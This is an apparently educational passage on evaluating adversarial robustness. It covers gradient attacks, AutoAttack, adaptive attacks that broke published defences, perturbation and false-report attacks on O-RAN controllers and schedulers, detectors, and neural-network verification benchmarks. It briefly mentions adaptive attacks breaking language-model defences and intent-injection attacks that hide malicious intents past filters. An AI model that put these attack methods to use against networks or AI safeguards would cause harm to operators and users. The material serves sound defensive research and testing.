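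A single step of 0.3 would have reached the same point. This one-step attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), and against a linear model no l-infinity attack can do better. In a neural network the gradient changes along the way, so recomputing it after each small step, as PGD does, usually finds more failures. PGD can still get stuck at a point where the loss is higher than at nearby points but lower than elsewhere in the ball. Testers restart it from several random points, which reduces this risk but does not eliminate it.

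### Why testers combine several attacks

PGD also fails where the gradient is uninformative. Goodfellow's staircase function, which defeated the CLEVER score, makes the gradient uninformative, and ordinary computer arithmetic can too. When a network scores one label far above the rest, the gradient of the loss can be so small that rounding errors swamp it. Reviewing earlier work in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) give both as reasons why PGD overestimated the robustness of many models.

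Different attacks fail on different inputs, so testers run several and count an input as robust only if all of them fail. Adding even a weaker attack can tighten the bound. Suppose the team with the jamming classifier adds an attack that succeeds on only 200 inputs, fewer than the 260 of its original attack. If the original attack failed on 40 of those 200, attacked accuracy falls from 70% to 66%.

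AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, packages this idea. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four parts:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and looks for any wrong label
- the same method aimed at particular wrong labels, with a loss that does not change when a network multiplies all its scores by a constant
- FAB, which looks for the shortest change that crosses the boundary between two labels
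- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and tries random changes to square patches of an image

AutoAttack's settings are fixed, so a researcher cannot weaken the test by choosing them badly. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the standard tool of RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. Fixed settings make results comparable, but they let a designer build a defence that defeats only its four attacks.

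### Defences that passed standard tests

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how a particular defence works and designs the attack to defeat it. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how often such attacks have overturned earlier results. Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detection methods they examined. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner studied nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had just accepted. Seven of these obscured the gradient without removing the failures, and adaptive attacks at least partly defeated all seven. Another evaluation tested thirteen defences from 2018 to 2020 and broke them all.

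An attacker can often get around an obscured gradient by computing it as if the obscuring step were not there. CLEVER's inventors did the same when they ignored the staircase function. The original tests of these defences were done in good faith, but they used attacks that could not find the failures, and the lack of failures was taken as evidence of robustness.

The defence that Yu and colleagues broke in 2026 defeated AutoAttack in another way. It gives a network with ten labels twenty outputs, so that each real label has a dummy partner. The designers train the network to assign attacked images to the dummy partner of the correct label. In use, the program translates dummy labels back into real ones, so an image of a cat that scores highest on "dummy cat" still counts as a cat.

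A standard attack lowers the score of the true label until some other label overtakes it. Here that label is usually the dummy partner, so the search leads to images that the network still gets right. Yu and colleagues wrote an attack that lowers both scores together. On one network with this defence, for changes of up to 8/255 of a pixel's range on CIFAR-10, they report these results:

| Attack | Attacked accuracy |
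|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error | 71.7% |
| PGD with a correction for rounding errors | 63.1% |
| PGD | 60.6% |
| AutoAttack | 56.8% |
| Adaptive attack, 100 steps | 35.6% |
| Adaptive attack, 1,000 steps | 26.4% |

All six figures are valid upper bounds on the same network's robust accuracy, but only the lowest is useful. The paper's main result is that the measured robust accuracy of a leading defence of this type fell from 58.6% under AutoAttack to 29.5%. The paper says that AutoAttack "certifies" the higher figure, but an attack cannot certify robustness. The usual margin of error would not have revealed the problem, because it covers only sampling error. With 10,000 test images, that would be about one percentage point, while the error from the weak search was 29 points.

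Similar reversals have happened in other fields. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks, some by people and some by programs, fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences for language models. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) finds that fixed attacks also overstated the strength of some privacy defences, which are meant to stop attackers from reconstructing a model's training data. Adversarial training has held up better than most methods, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, although it does not protect against kinds of perturbation left out of the training.

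### Experiments on network models

Researchers who attack network models often report lost throughput instead of accuracy. As with accuracy, the loss they measure is a lower bound on the worst possible loss, because a more damaging attack may exist. *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* (2026) maps published experiments onto the open RAN architecture and finds that most concern the controllers and their xApps, while far fewer concern the distributed and central units.

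The experiments also differ in how much of the network was real. Gajjar and colleagues attacked an xApp on a testbed with real radio transmissions and an rApp on a commercial emulator, which imitates phones and cells in software. *KPI Poisoning* (Alimohammadi, Chatzimiltis and colleagues, 2025) also used a commercial emulator. *Rogue Cell* (Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues, 2025) connected a simulated radio network to real controller software. *FGGM* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2025) and *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2020) used only simulations.

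| Study | Target | Where the experiment ran | What the attacker knows | What the attacker alters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gajjar and colleagues | Interference classifier (xApp) | Radio testbed | The model's inputs and labels | Stored spectrum images or measurements |
| Gajjar and colleagues | Power-saving classifier (rApp) | Recorded city data, emulator | The model's inputs and labels | Stored load figures |
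| Kim and colleagues | Classifier of radio signals | Simulation | Varies from everything to typical radio conditions only | The signal that reaches the receiver |
| Le and colleagues | Scheduler | Simulation | The scheduler's model, but not other users' current data | CSI of the attackers' own phones |
| Aizikovich and colleagues | Predictor of service quality | Simulated radio network, real controller software | How the network steers traffic | Reports from the attacker's own cell |
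| Alimohammadi and colleagues | Measurement reports that xApps use | Emulator | Nothing about the models | Reports about selected phones |

### An interference classifier on a radio testbed

The testbed of Gajjar and colleagues has one base station, a computer that acts as a phone, a jammer and a near-real-time controller. An xApp, a program that runs on the controller, examines spectrograms, which are images of signal strength by time and frequency, to detect whether the jammer is active. The base station adjusts its data encoding to suit the state of the link when the xApp detects interference, and keeps the encoding fixed otherwise.

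The attacker is a malicious app that can read the spectrograms and the xApp's decisions and write to the shared data. It trains a copy of the model on 3,000 observed decisions and uses the copy to compute perturbations. The table shows how often the xApp was still right. "Tailored" means a new perturbation for each image, computed with FGSM, and "reusable" means one perturbation for all images. DenseNet and MobileNet are standard image networks, and MobileNet is the smaller and faster of the two.

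| Copy and perturbation | ε = 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same design as the xApp, tailored | 54.8% | 22.0% | 5.8% | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| Same design as the xApp, reusable | 94.8% | 90.2% | 72.9% | 60.3% | 35.8% |
| DenseNet, tailored | 91.8% | 87.2% | 66.2% | 39.8% | 22.1% |
| DenseNet, reusable | 99.4% | 98.8% | 89.2% | 74.5% | 37.3% |
| MobileNet, tailored | 96.5% | 89.9% | 63.6% | 48.9% | 38.2% |
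| MobileNet, reusable | 99.3% | 96.9% | 92.7% | 84.7% | 59.8% |

Half the spectrograms contain interference, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. If the attacker's copy happens to have the same design as the xApp, the smallest tailored perturbation lowers the xApp's accuracy almost to that level. With the other two designs, the attacker needs much larger perturbations. Even a poor copy can be effective: a single-layer network matched the xApp's output on only 62% of images, but perturbations tailored with it cut accuracy to 47% at ε = 0.5.

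These perturbations are large by the standards of image research. If pixels run from 0 to 1, as they usually do in such models, ε = 0.5 lets the attacker change each pixel by half its range, compared with about 0.03 in the usual CIFAR-10 tests. A person might notice such a change in a photograph, but nobody looks at an xApp's spectrograms, so the attacker only has to evade any automatic checks the operator runs. At ε = 0.05, the reusable perturbations from DenseNet and MobileNet had almost no effect.

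Reusable perturbations still suit the time limits better. A tailored perturbation took 1.4 seconds to compute on MobileNet and 4 seconds on DenseNet, so the attacker would have missed 64.5% and 87.5% of the spectrograms respectively. In the live test, the reusable perturbation kept the xApp from detecting the jammer, and the base station kept its fixed encoding. Throughput fell and more data blocks arrived with errors. Gajjar and colleagues plot these losses but give no average.

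A second version of the xApp uses four radio measurements instead of an image and has a clean accuracy of 97.9%. The attack also worked on this version. Ordinary testing would find this version's weakness more easily, because random noise misses fewer failures when a model has only four inputs.

### A power-saving program on an emulator

The power-saving rApp reads the load on a group of neighbouring cells and chooses one of six commands that switch one or both of two extra cells on or off. The attacker wants a particular command, so Gajjar and colleagues counted how often a reusable perturbation produced that command and how often it produced any wrong command. They used 40 days of load data from a real city network.

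At ε = 0.5, perturbations computed on the rApp's own model produced the chosen command 78.6% of the time and some wrong command 95.3% of the time. For perturbations computed on the best copy, a MobileNet, the rates were 68.8% and 90.0%. At ε = 0.05, perturbations from every copy produced the chosen command at most 6% of the time.

Some of the results in between cannot be the true worst case. With a DenseNet copy, the success rate for the chosen command was 1.7% at ε = 0.1, 0% at 0.2, 44.6% at 0.3 and 32.4% at 0.5. Every perturbation allowed at one ε is also allowed at any larger ε, so the best possible attack cannot get worse as ε grows. Gajjar and colleagues suggest that the drop at 0.2 comes from clipping, which keeps the altered figures within their valid range. Whatever the cause, the search missed better perturbations at 0.2 and 0.5.

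The emulated network had three large cells for coverage and six small ones for extra capacity. The attack switched off two of the small cells at the busiest time. Their users moved to the overlapping large cell and overloaded it, and total throughput dropped sharply. This result, too, appears only as a curve.

### Adversarial training and distillation

Gajjar and colleagues tried two defences that add no delay when the model is in use. For adversarial training, they added seven altered versions of each of 1,500 spectrograms to the training data. For defensive distillation, they trained a new model on the graded scores of an old one instead of plain labels. This smooths the boundary between labels and gives an attacker less gradient to follow.

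Distillation barely helped the xApp. The attacker had to increase the average perturbation by only 0.05 to succeed again, probably because the attack uses a copy trained on the defended model's decisions and doesn't need that model's gradient. With adversarial training, the required increase was 0.16, but the attack still succeeded at an average perturbation of 0.35. Adversarial training was also better overall on the rApp, although distillation worked better against small perturbations.

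The test of adversarial training on the rApp favored the defender. The altered training examples came from the same DenseNet design that the attacker used, so the defender had in effect trained against the attack it would face. The attacker also had only a copy of the model. An attacker with the real model, or one who used a method that the training did not cover, might succeed with smaller changes.

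### Perturbations sent by radio

Unlike the malicious app in these experiments, a nearby transmitter cannot set stored numbers exactly, because the radio channel weakens its signal and shifts its phase. Kim and colleagues simulated how this affects an attack. Their classifier takes 128 samples of a signal and identifies which of 11 modulation types (ways of encoding data in a radio wave) the signal uses.

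A perturbation designed as if it would arrive unchanged had hardly any effect at low power. In the linear model with 1,024 inputs, a channel that flipped the signs of the attacker's changes at random would likewise turn them into random noise.

A perturbation that accounted for the channel reduced accuracy substantially at the same power. It worked only on the receiver Kim and colleagues had designed it for, and did not affect a second receiver whose signal took a different path. They could deceive two receivers with one transmission only by accounting for both channels. Knowing the channel helped the attacker more than knowing the exact signal under attack.

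This weakens the earlier warning that one reusable perturbation could make ten neighbouring cells fail together, though only for radio attackers and not for a malicious app that writes to shared data. It also means that a test that adds perturbations directly to the receiver's input assumes a stronger attacker than a transmitter across the street. Even the simulated attacker may be too strong, since Kim and colleagues assume that the attacker's signal arrives perfectly synchronized with the genuine one. They also tested a defence based on randomized smoothing.

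### False channel reports to a scheduler

A base station with several antennas can serve several phones at once on the same frequency if their signals do not interfere too much. Choosing the best group of phones is hard, so researchers have used reinforcement learning to train schedulers that do it quickly. Le and colleagues attacked a scheduler that chooses the group from each user's channel state information (CSI) and data rates.

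The attackers control some of the phones and have obtained a copy of the scheduler. They do not know the other users' current CSI, but they can get a plausible range from the average and spread of the training values, which are stored in the copy. They look for one set of false reports that works across the whole range and send it throughout the attack. To find it, Le and colleagues compute bounds on the scheduler's output, using a formal verification technique explained in the next section. They compare this method with random false reports and with a form of PGD that uses a sample of 100 possible situations.

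With eight users, half of them attackers, the results for the worst-served honest user were:

| False reports | Data rate |
|---|---|
| None | 88.5 MB/s |
| From PGD on sampled situations | 52.3 MB/s |
| From bounds over the whole range | 26.6 MB/s |

The last figure is a loss of 70%. Testing the scheduler only with PGD would have shown a loss of about 41%. With 16 users, again half of them attackers, the bounding method cut the rate by 46%.

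Le and colleagues also state that a single attacker can cut a victim's throughput by up to 9.5% relative to its level when the attacker sends random reports. Random reports also did harm, and in the eight-user network they made the trained scheduler no better than one that chooses users at random. The loss a single attacker causes compared with no attack is therefore unclear.

The attack on the 16-user network would be hard to notice. It made the division of capacity clearly less equal but did not change the distribution of the score that the scheduler had learned to maximise, which weighs each user's current rate against what that user has already received. An operator who monitored only that score would have seen nothing wrong. The false values in these tests also stayed within two standard deviations of the average, so a simple range check would probably have accepted them.

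The search was again incomplete. When Le and colleagues allowed the attackers a wider range, up to three standard deviations, the attack became weaker, though a perfect search would have done at least as well as it did in the narrower range. The simulation covered only half a second of network time, in 500 slots of one millisecond each. The scheduler had received no adversarial training, so one with that training might do better.

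### A cell that exaggerates its quality

Operators increasingly share networks, and one that serves another's customers may be paid for each of them. Aizikovich and colleagues consider a dishonest operator in a shared network. The operator's cell sends slightly false performance figures to the controller, where one xApp predicts the service quality each phone would get from each cell and another uses those predictions to assign phones to cells. The operator knows how this process works and trains a substitute model for the predictor.

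The simulation had six cells and 50 moving phones, and was run first with honest reports and then with the attack, from the same starting positions. The attacking cell served an average of 4.27 phones in the honest run and 10.61 under attack. That is about two and a half times as many, an increase of 148%, although the paper's abstract describes it as "248.5% greater". A neighbouring cell's average fell from 14.34 phones to 8.21. When two cells sent false reports, the same neighbour lost half its phones.

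The runs being compared had to use the same starting positions, because chance alone had a large effect. One of the other cells averaged 14.0 phones in one honest run and 6.8 in another. Even with the same starting positions, each comparison rests on a single pair of runs. Aizikovich and colleagues describe the harm to users, who get poorer service from a cell that is not their best option, but do not measure it.

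In an earlier attack on a learned policy for assigning phones to cells, PGD perturbations reportedly cut coverage by up to 50%, while jamming cut it by up to 25%.

### Detectors and the attacks that test them

Several of these groups propose detecting false inputs instead of making the model robust to them. Aizikovich and colleagues trained a detector on genuine reports. It raises an alarm when a cell's figures do not fit that cell's history and the state of the other cells. In their test, it detected every attack, 95.8% of its alarms were correct, and its overall accuracy was 99.2%.

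The attacker in that test designed his reports to mislead the quality predictor without trying to evade the detector. An adaptive attacker would look for reports that do both. Carlini and Wagner defeated ten detectors this way, so the 99.2% figure is weak evidence of how the detector would perform against an attacker who knew about it.

Alimohammadi and colleagues used unoptimised false reports. On an emulated network of 50 phones and three base stations, they replaced some of the phones' figures with random ones whose average and spread were 1.2 to 1.5 times the normal values. Their detector caught 62% to 99% of the false reports, and did best when the exaggeration was large and when it could examine a longer series of reports.

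According to the study, smaller exaggerations are harder to detect but would probably do less damage. That is reasonable for random changes, but a small, carefully chosen perturbation can do a lot of damage. The study rates the likely harm by judgement rather than measurement, with traffic steering and energy saving most at risk. The detector needs 40 to 50 milliseconds for each check, which the study describes as acceptable for near-real-time control, but the fastest xApps have to act within 10 milliseconds.

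Mayhoub and colleagues describe a more complex design, in which one xApp assesses the risk from each phone, another detects misbehaviour and an rApp manages the response. Each stage would need its own adaptive test, because an attacker has to get past only the weakest combination of stages.

A 2026 experiment by the University of Ottawa and Nokia Bell Labs shows how much test results depend on the choice of attacks. It concerns operators' intents, which software translates into network settings. According to Help Net Security's *Intent injection attacks are a new worry for AI-native 6G networks*, the researchers assume an attacker with a stolen access key who hides malicious intents among routine ones. They created 1,100 intents, partly with a language model. The malicious ones came from 20 basic attacks, each with nine variants. A simple filter based on 88 suspicious terms caught only about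 10% of the malicious intents.

The researchers expected the timing of requests to reveal attackers, so they wrote four timing patterns: a steady average pace, random timing, speeding up, and slowing down. They tested two detectors on runs of up to six requests. One was trained on labelled examples and caught between 75% and 96% of the malicious runs, depending on the pattern. The other was trained only on normal traffic. It beat every other method on three of the four patterns but missed about a third of the malicious runs that came at a steady pace.

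A detector's average over the four patterns measures how well it does against an attacker who picks one at random, but an attacker who knows which detector is in use will pick the pattern it handles worst. Against that attacker, the detector trained on normal traffic catches about 67% of malicious runs and the one trained on labelled examples catches about 75%. The detector trained on normal traffic is therefore the worse choice, even though it does better on most patterns. Both figures are upper bounds, because a real attacker can use timings and wordings that the researchers never scripted.

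## Deterministic certificates: interval bounds, linear bounds and Lipschitz constants

A failed attack does not prove that a model is robust, so verifiers compute bounds on the model's output that hold for every input in a region. The methods in this section are deterministic, so their guarantees do not depend on random samples and have no probability of error.

### The verification problem

A verification problem consists of a model, a region of inputs and a property of the output. The verifier has to decide whether the property holds for every input in the region. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write this as

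F(x) > 0 for every x in B

where B is a box, so each input has its own lower and upper limit. An l-infinity ball is a box whose sides all have the same length. To prove that a classifier is robust at an input, the verifier takes F to be the margin of the correct label over a rival, and proves the inequality for every rival.

Other properties fit the same form. For example, an operator might want proof that a power-saving program never switches off a cell whose load exceeds 80%. The verifier must show that, for every input, either the load is at most 80% or the score for "on" is higher than the score for "off".

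The following network is small enough to verify by hand. Its inputs x1 and x2 each lie between −1 and 1, and it computes

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

y = 3.5 − h1 − h2

ReLU is a common step in neural networks that returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. One can think of x1 and x2 as an attacker's changes to two measurements, and of y as the margin of "clear" over "jammed". Without any changes, y is 3.5. The claim to prove is that y stays positive whatever the attacker does. It is true, because the smallest possible value of y is 1.5, but not every method can prove it:

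| Method | Proven lower limit on y | Proves the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | −0.5 | No |
| Linear bounds | 0.5 | Yes |
| Lipschitz constant, l2 norm | 0.67 | Yes |
| Splitting both ReLUs into cases | 1.5 (exact) | Yes |

### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation works forward through the network and computes the range of each quantity from the ranges of the quantities before it:

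1. Both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 lie between −2 and 2.
2. ReLU turns negative values into 0, so h1 and h2 lie between 0 and 2.
3. Therefore y lies between 3.5 − 2 − 2 = −0.5 and 3.5.

These limits are correct but too loose to prove the claim. h1 reaches 2 only at the corner (1, 1), and h2 reaches 2 only at (1, −1). The calculation adds the two maxima as if the attacker could choose both corners at once, because it keeps the range of each quantity but not how both depend on the same inputs. This error tends to grow with each layer of a deep network.

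Interval bounds take about as much computation as running the network twice. They are exact for a single weighted sum, such as the linear model with 1,024 inputs, because each input appears only once.

Dividing the region can tighten the interval bounds. If x2 is between 0 and 1, then x1 − x2 is at most 1, so h2 is at most 1 and y is at least 0.5. The same argument works for x2 between −1 and 0, with h1 and h2 exchanged. Bounding the two halves separately therefore proves the claim, which a single interval calculation over the whole region could not do.

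### Linear bounds

Linear bounds keep track of how each quantity depends on the inputs. Two well-known versions are CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues published in 2018, the same year as their CLEVER score, and DeepPoly, which Singh and colleagues published in 2019. Both enclose each ReLU between two straight lines. If the ReLU's input z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, the upper line is

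h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

This line meets the ReLU at both ends of the range. For z between −2 and 2, it gives the bound h ≤ z/2 + 1. The gap is widest at z = 0, where the line is at 1 and the ReLU is at 0. If the range of z does not cross zero, the ReLU is a straight line over that range and the method makes no error.

In the worked network, the upper lines give

h1 + h2 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2

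y ≥ 3.5 − (x1 + 2) = 1.5 − x1 ≥ 0.5

This proves the claim. The improvement over intervals comes from x2, which cancels because a change that raises one ReLU's input lowers the other's.

In a larger network, the verifier works backward from the output:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's ReLUs.
2. Replace each ReLU with a line. For a lower limit on the output, use the lower line if the ReLU's weight is positive and the upper line if it is negative.
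3. Substitute the formula for the layer before, and repeat until only the network's inputs remain.
4. Find the minimum of the resulting linear formula by setting each input to its lower limit if its coefficient is positive and to its upper limit if it is negative.

According to Li and colleagues, one such pass takes about as long as computing a gradient. Each ReLU's lines depend on its l and u, which the verifier can find by first running the same procedure with that ReLU's input treated as the output. The method also works for other functions, such as sines and products, as long as a program can find straight lines above and below them.

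Attackers can use bounds too, as Le and colleagues did to find their most damaging false channel reports.

### Optimised slopes

The proof above used only the upper lines. An upper limit on y requires the lower lines, whose slope we can choose because h ≥ αz is valid for any α between 0 and 1.

Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 4. Setting both slopes to ½ gives y ≤ 3.5 − x1 ≤ 4.5, which is too loose to prove this. Setting both to 0 gives y ≤ 3.5, which is exact. In general, the upper bound is 3.5 plus twice the larger slope, so the proof succeeds if neither slope exceeds ¼.

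A large network has thousands of slopes, and the best values depend on the weights and the region. CROWN sets each slope by a fixed rule. Its successor α-CROWN adjusts the slopes with gradient steps, much as PGD adjusts a perturbation, until the bound stops improving or time runs out.

Stopping this search early is safe because every choice of slopes gives a valid bound, and a poor choice only makes the bound looser. Stopping an attack early, however, can make the model look more robust than it is.

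### Branch and bound

Now suppose the claim is that y always exceeds 1. Linear bounds only show that y is at least 0.5, and no attack can find a counterexample because the claim is true. The remaining error comes from the two ReLUs whose inputs can be either positive or negative. A ReLU is active when it passes its input on and inactive when it returns 0. Splitting both ReLUs into these cases leaves nothing to approximate:

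| h1 | h2 | Formula for y | Lower limit on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | 3.5 − 2x1 | 1.5 |
| Active | Inactive | 3.5 − x1 − x2 | 1.5 |
| Inactive | Active | 3.5 − x1 + x2 | 1.5 |
| Inactive | Inactive | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The network reaches 1.5 at every point where x1 = 1, so this limit is the exact minimum.

With k undecided ReLUs there can be 2ᵏ cases. A small network with 300 ReLUs could have about 2 × 10⁹⁰, too many to check one by one. Branch and bound avoids checking most of them individually. The verifier splits one ReLU into its two cases, computes linear bounds for each, discards any case the bounds settle, and splits another ReLU in each case that remains.

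Each case comes with conditions that can tighten the bounds. When both ReLUs are active, y = 3.5 − 2x1, which could be as high as 5.5 if x1 were −1. But both ReLUs are inactive or at zero when x1 = −1, so that point does not belong to this case. The β-CROWN method takes account of this by adding each condition with a multiplier β that is at least 0:

y ≤ 3.5 − 2x1 + β1(x1 + x2) + β2(x1 − x2)

Both brackets are at least 0 when the ReLUs are active, so the right-hand side is still an upper limit. With β1 = β2 = 1, x1 and x2 cancel, and the limit falls from 5.5 to 3.5. The verifier α,β-CROWN searches for good values of α and β while it splits.

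A verifier can also split the box of inputs, as in the interval example. Li and colleagues describe two rules for choosing which input to split. One picks the input with the longest side of the box. The other multiplies the length of each side by the absolute value of that input's coefficient in the linear bound, and picks the input with the largest product. In the worked network the bound is 1.5 − x1, so the second rule picks x1. Splitting it at 0 gives lower limits of 2.17 and 0.83 for the two halves. The first limit is already above 1, so the verifier splits only the second half, at x1 = 0.5, which gives limits of 1.7 and 1.1. The three resulting boxes together prove that y exceeds 1.

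Splitting the input region into smaller boxes works well for models with few inputs. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at the same time. For images, splitting inputs usually produces too many boxes, so verifiers tend to split ReLUs instead.

For control problems, α,β-CROWN typically begins with a PGD attack, because a counterexample ends the search. If the attack fails, it computes linear bounds without splitting, and if these are too loose, it starts branch and bound. If time runs out first, it reports "unknown".

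### Sound and complete verifiers

Interval and linear bounds are sound, meaning they never certify a false property, because even loose bounds always contain the true range of outputs. Without splitting, they are incomplete. For example, linear bounds give neither a proof nor a counterexample for the claim that y exceeds 1.

Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks, meaning that given enough time it always finds either a proof or a counterexample, because the number of cases is finite and the network is linear in each case. However, the time needed can be impractically long. Networks with curved activation functions, such as sigmoids, are harder still. Splitting shrinks the gap between the curve and the lines that bound it but never removes it, so a verifier may never settle a property if the worst output lies exactly on the limit.

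### Why verification can take so long

In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. You can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but finding one can be as hard as solving 3-SAT. 3-SAT is the problem of choosing true or false for each variable in a logical formula so that the whole formula is true.

A ReLU network can represent such a formula. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The condition "a or b or not c" fails only if a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, which is also the only case in which ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 rather than 0. The formula therefore holds when the ReLUs for all its conditions return 0. The network must also rule out values between 0 and 1, so for each variable x it outputs x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 at both ends and positive in between. A verifier that can decide whether all these outputs can be 0 at once can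 also decide whether the formula is satisfiable.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems built in a similar way. The set contains 50 formulas with a solution and 50 without, each with up to 100 variables, so the organisers know every answer in advance. Four of the 13 tools in the competition solved all 100 correctly.

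The P versus NP question, whether a fast method exists for all NP-complete problems, remains open. NP-completeness describes the hardest networks of a given size, so researchers need experiments to find out how hard trained networks are to verify.

### The verification competition

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. The organisers run all tools on rented computers of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

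The main track of VNN-COMP 2025 had 16 benchmarks (sets of related problems) with a total of 2,699 properties. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 of them (95.4%), according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. NeuralSAT came second and PyRAT third.

The 2026 main track had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 properties. α,β-CROWN won again, settling 3,164 properties, or 93.8%. Vibecheck was close behind with 3,108. Two people at Stony Brook University had built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. PyRAT settled 2,679 and NeuralSAT 2,637.

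The problems changed between 2025 and 2026, so the lower percentage in 2026 does not mean that verifiers got worse. The overall figure also depends heavily on one benchmark of small sentence classifiers. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 of its properties in both years. Without that benchmark, the winner's share was 92.3% in 2025 and 90.9% in 2026.

The next table shows results for seven of the 2026 benchmarks. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that runs a PGD attack and then computes linear bounds, with optimised slopes but no splitting.

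| Benchmark | Parameters | Numbers per input | Average time limit | Settled by α,β-CROWN | Settled by SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 100% | 49.5% |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds | 100% | 76.2% |
| Malware classification | 102,000–1.5 million | about 4,000 | 100 seconds | 100% | 99.3% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 80.0% | 16.5% |
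| Photographs (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds | 88.5% | 17.5% |
| Photographs, vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 61.5% | None |
| Photographs (ImageNet, VGG16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes | 100% | None |

A network's parameter count is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The largest network has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Some of these properties allow changes to only a single pixel, which leaves most of the network's ReLUs unaffected. Transformers also multiply quantities that both depend on the input, and these products are harder to bound with linear functions than a ReLU is.

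Comparing SuperSimple with α,β-CROWN shows how much the splitting contributes. SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples to α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but only 544 proofs to its 1,982. So a simple attack finds most of the failures that the best verifier finds, but most of the proofs need more than linear bounds. The comparison is somewhat unfair to linear bounds, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and the designers of several benchmarks had removed properties that plain CROWN could prove.

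Verifying the aircraft networks has become much faster. When researchers first verified these properties, it took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 within the limit of about two minutes each, and α,β-CROWN often needed about two seconds.

Even the best tools can fail to verify or refute the robustness of networks trained to be certifiable. For a 2026 benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen trained six such image networks and ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness properties, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each. It timed out on 2,994 properties, about 5% of the total, and on one network it timed out on 14%.

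These times suit checks before deployment. They are too long for a live xApp, which has at most a second to act.

### Wrong verdicts

A program can return false proofs even when the method it implements is sound. The organisers discover such errors when another tool produces a counterexample. In 2025 they found that, because of rounding, some counterexamples broke a property on one computer but narrowly failed to do so on another. They therefore scored the results both with an exact check and with a tolerance of one millionth. The counts in the table also include claimed counterexamples that were missing or invalid.

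| Tool | 2025, exact check | 2025, with tolerance | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | did not enter | did not enter | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| ACT | did not enter | did not enter | 10 |
| SuperSimple | did not enter | did not enter | 14 |
| Agate | did not enter | did not enter | 955 |

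Agate's developer blames its poor result partly on a late bug that made its counterexamples invalid. SobolBox has a more basic problem, which is that the true range of outputs may be wider than the range it finds. It runs the network at well-spread points, searches near the most extreme outputs, and reports a proof if no output it finds breaks the property. CLEVER has the same weakness, and SobolBox's developer describes such verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". On the sentence classifiers in 2025, the tolerance turned 382 of SobolBox's 795 accepted proofs into errors.

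NNV's ranking reversed in a similar way. In 2025 it reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 properties and came first on that benchmark under the exact check. When the check included the tolerance, 19 of those proofs counted as wrong and NNV came last. One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the false proofs.

The clearest evidence is a benchmark of 50 properties that are all false by design and whose counterexamples ordinary attacks tend to miss. In 2025 CORA reported proofs for 18 of the properties and NeuralSAT for 12, and both earned points for them under the exact check. The α,β-CROWN team, which had proposed the benchmark, found counterexamples for all 50.

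In 2026 the organisers tightened the rules, so an input must now lie strictly inside the permitted region. If its output breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets its points, but the organisers do not use that input to penalise other tools.

Some false proofs may still go unnoticed. In 2026, ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties of the vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most cases in which an attack succeeded. Kaulen and colleagues include the designers' warning that the benchmark may therefore not expose unsound tools. ACT may use a better method for these networks, but the lack of a penalty does not show that the other 77 proofs are correct. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

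### Lipschitz constants from layer norms

The methods so far start from a particular region of inputs, whereas a Lipschitz constant can cover all inputs. CLEVER divides the margin by an estimated Lipschitz constant, but the result is a certificate only if the divisor is a proven upper bound on the constant.

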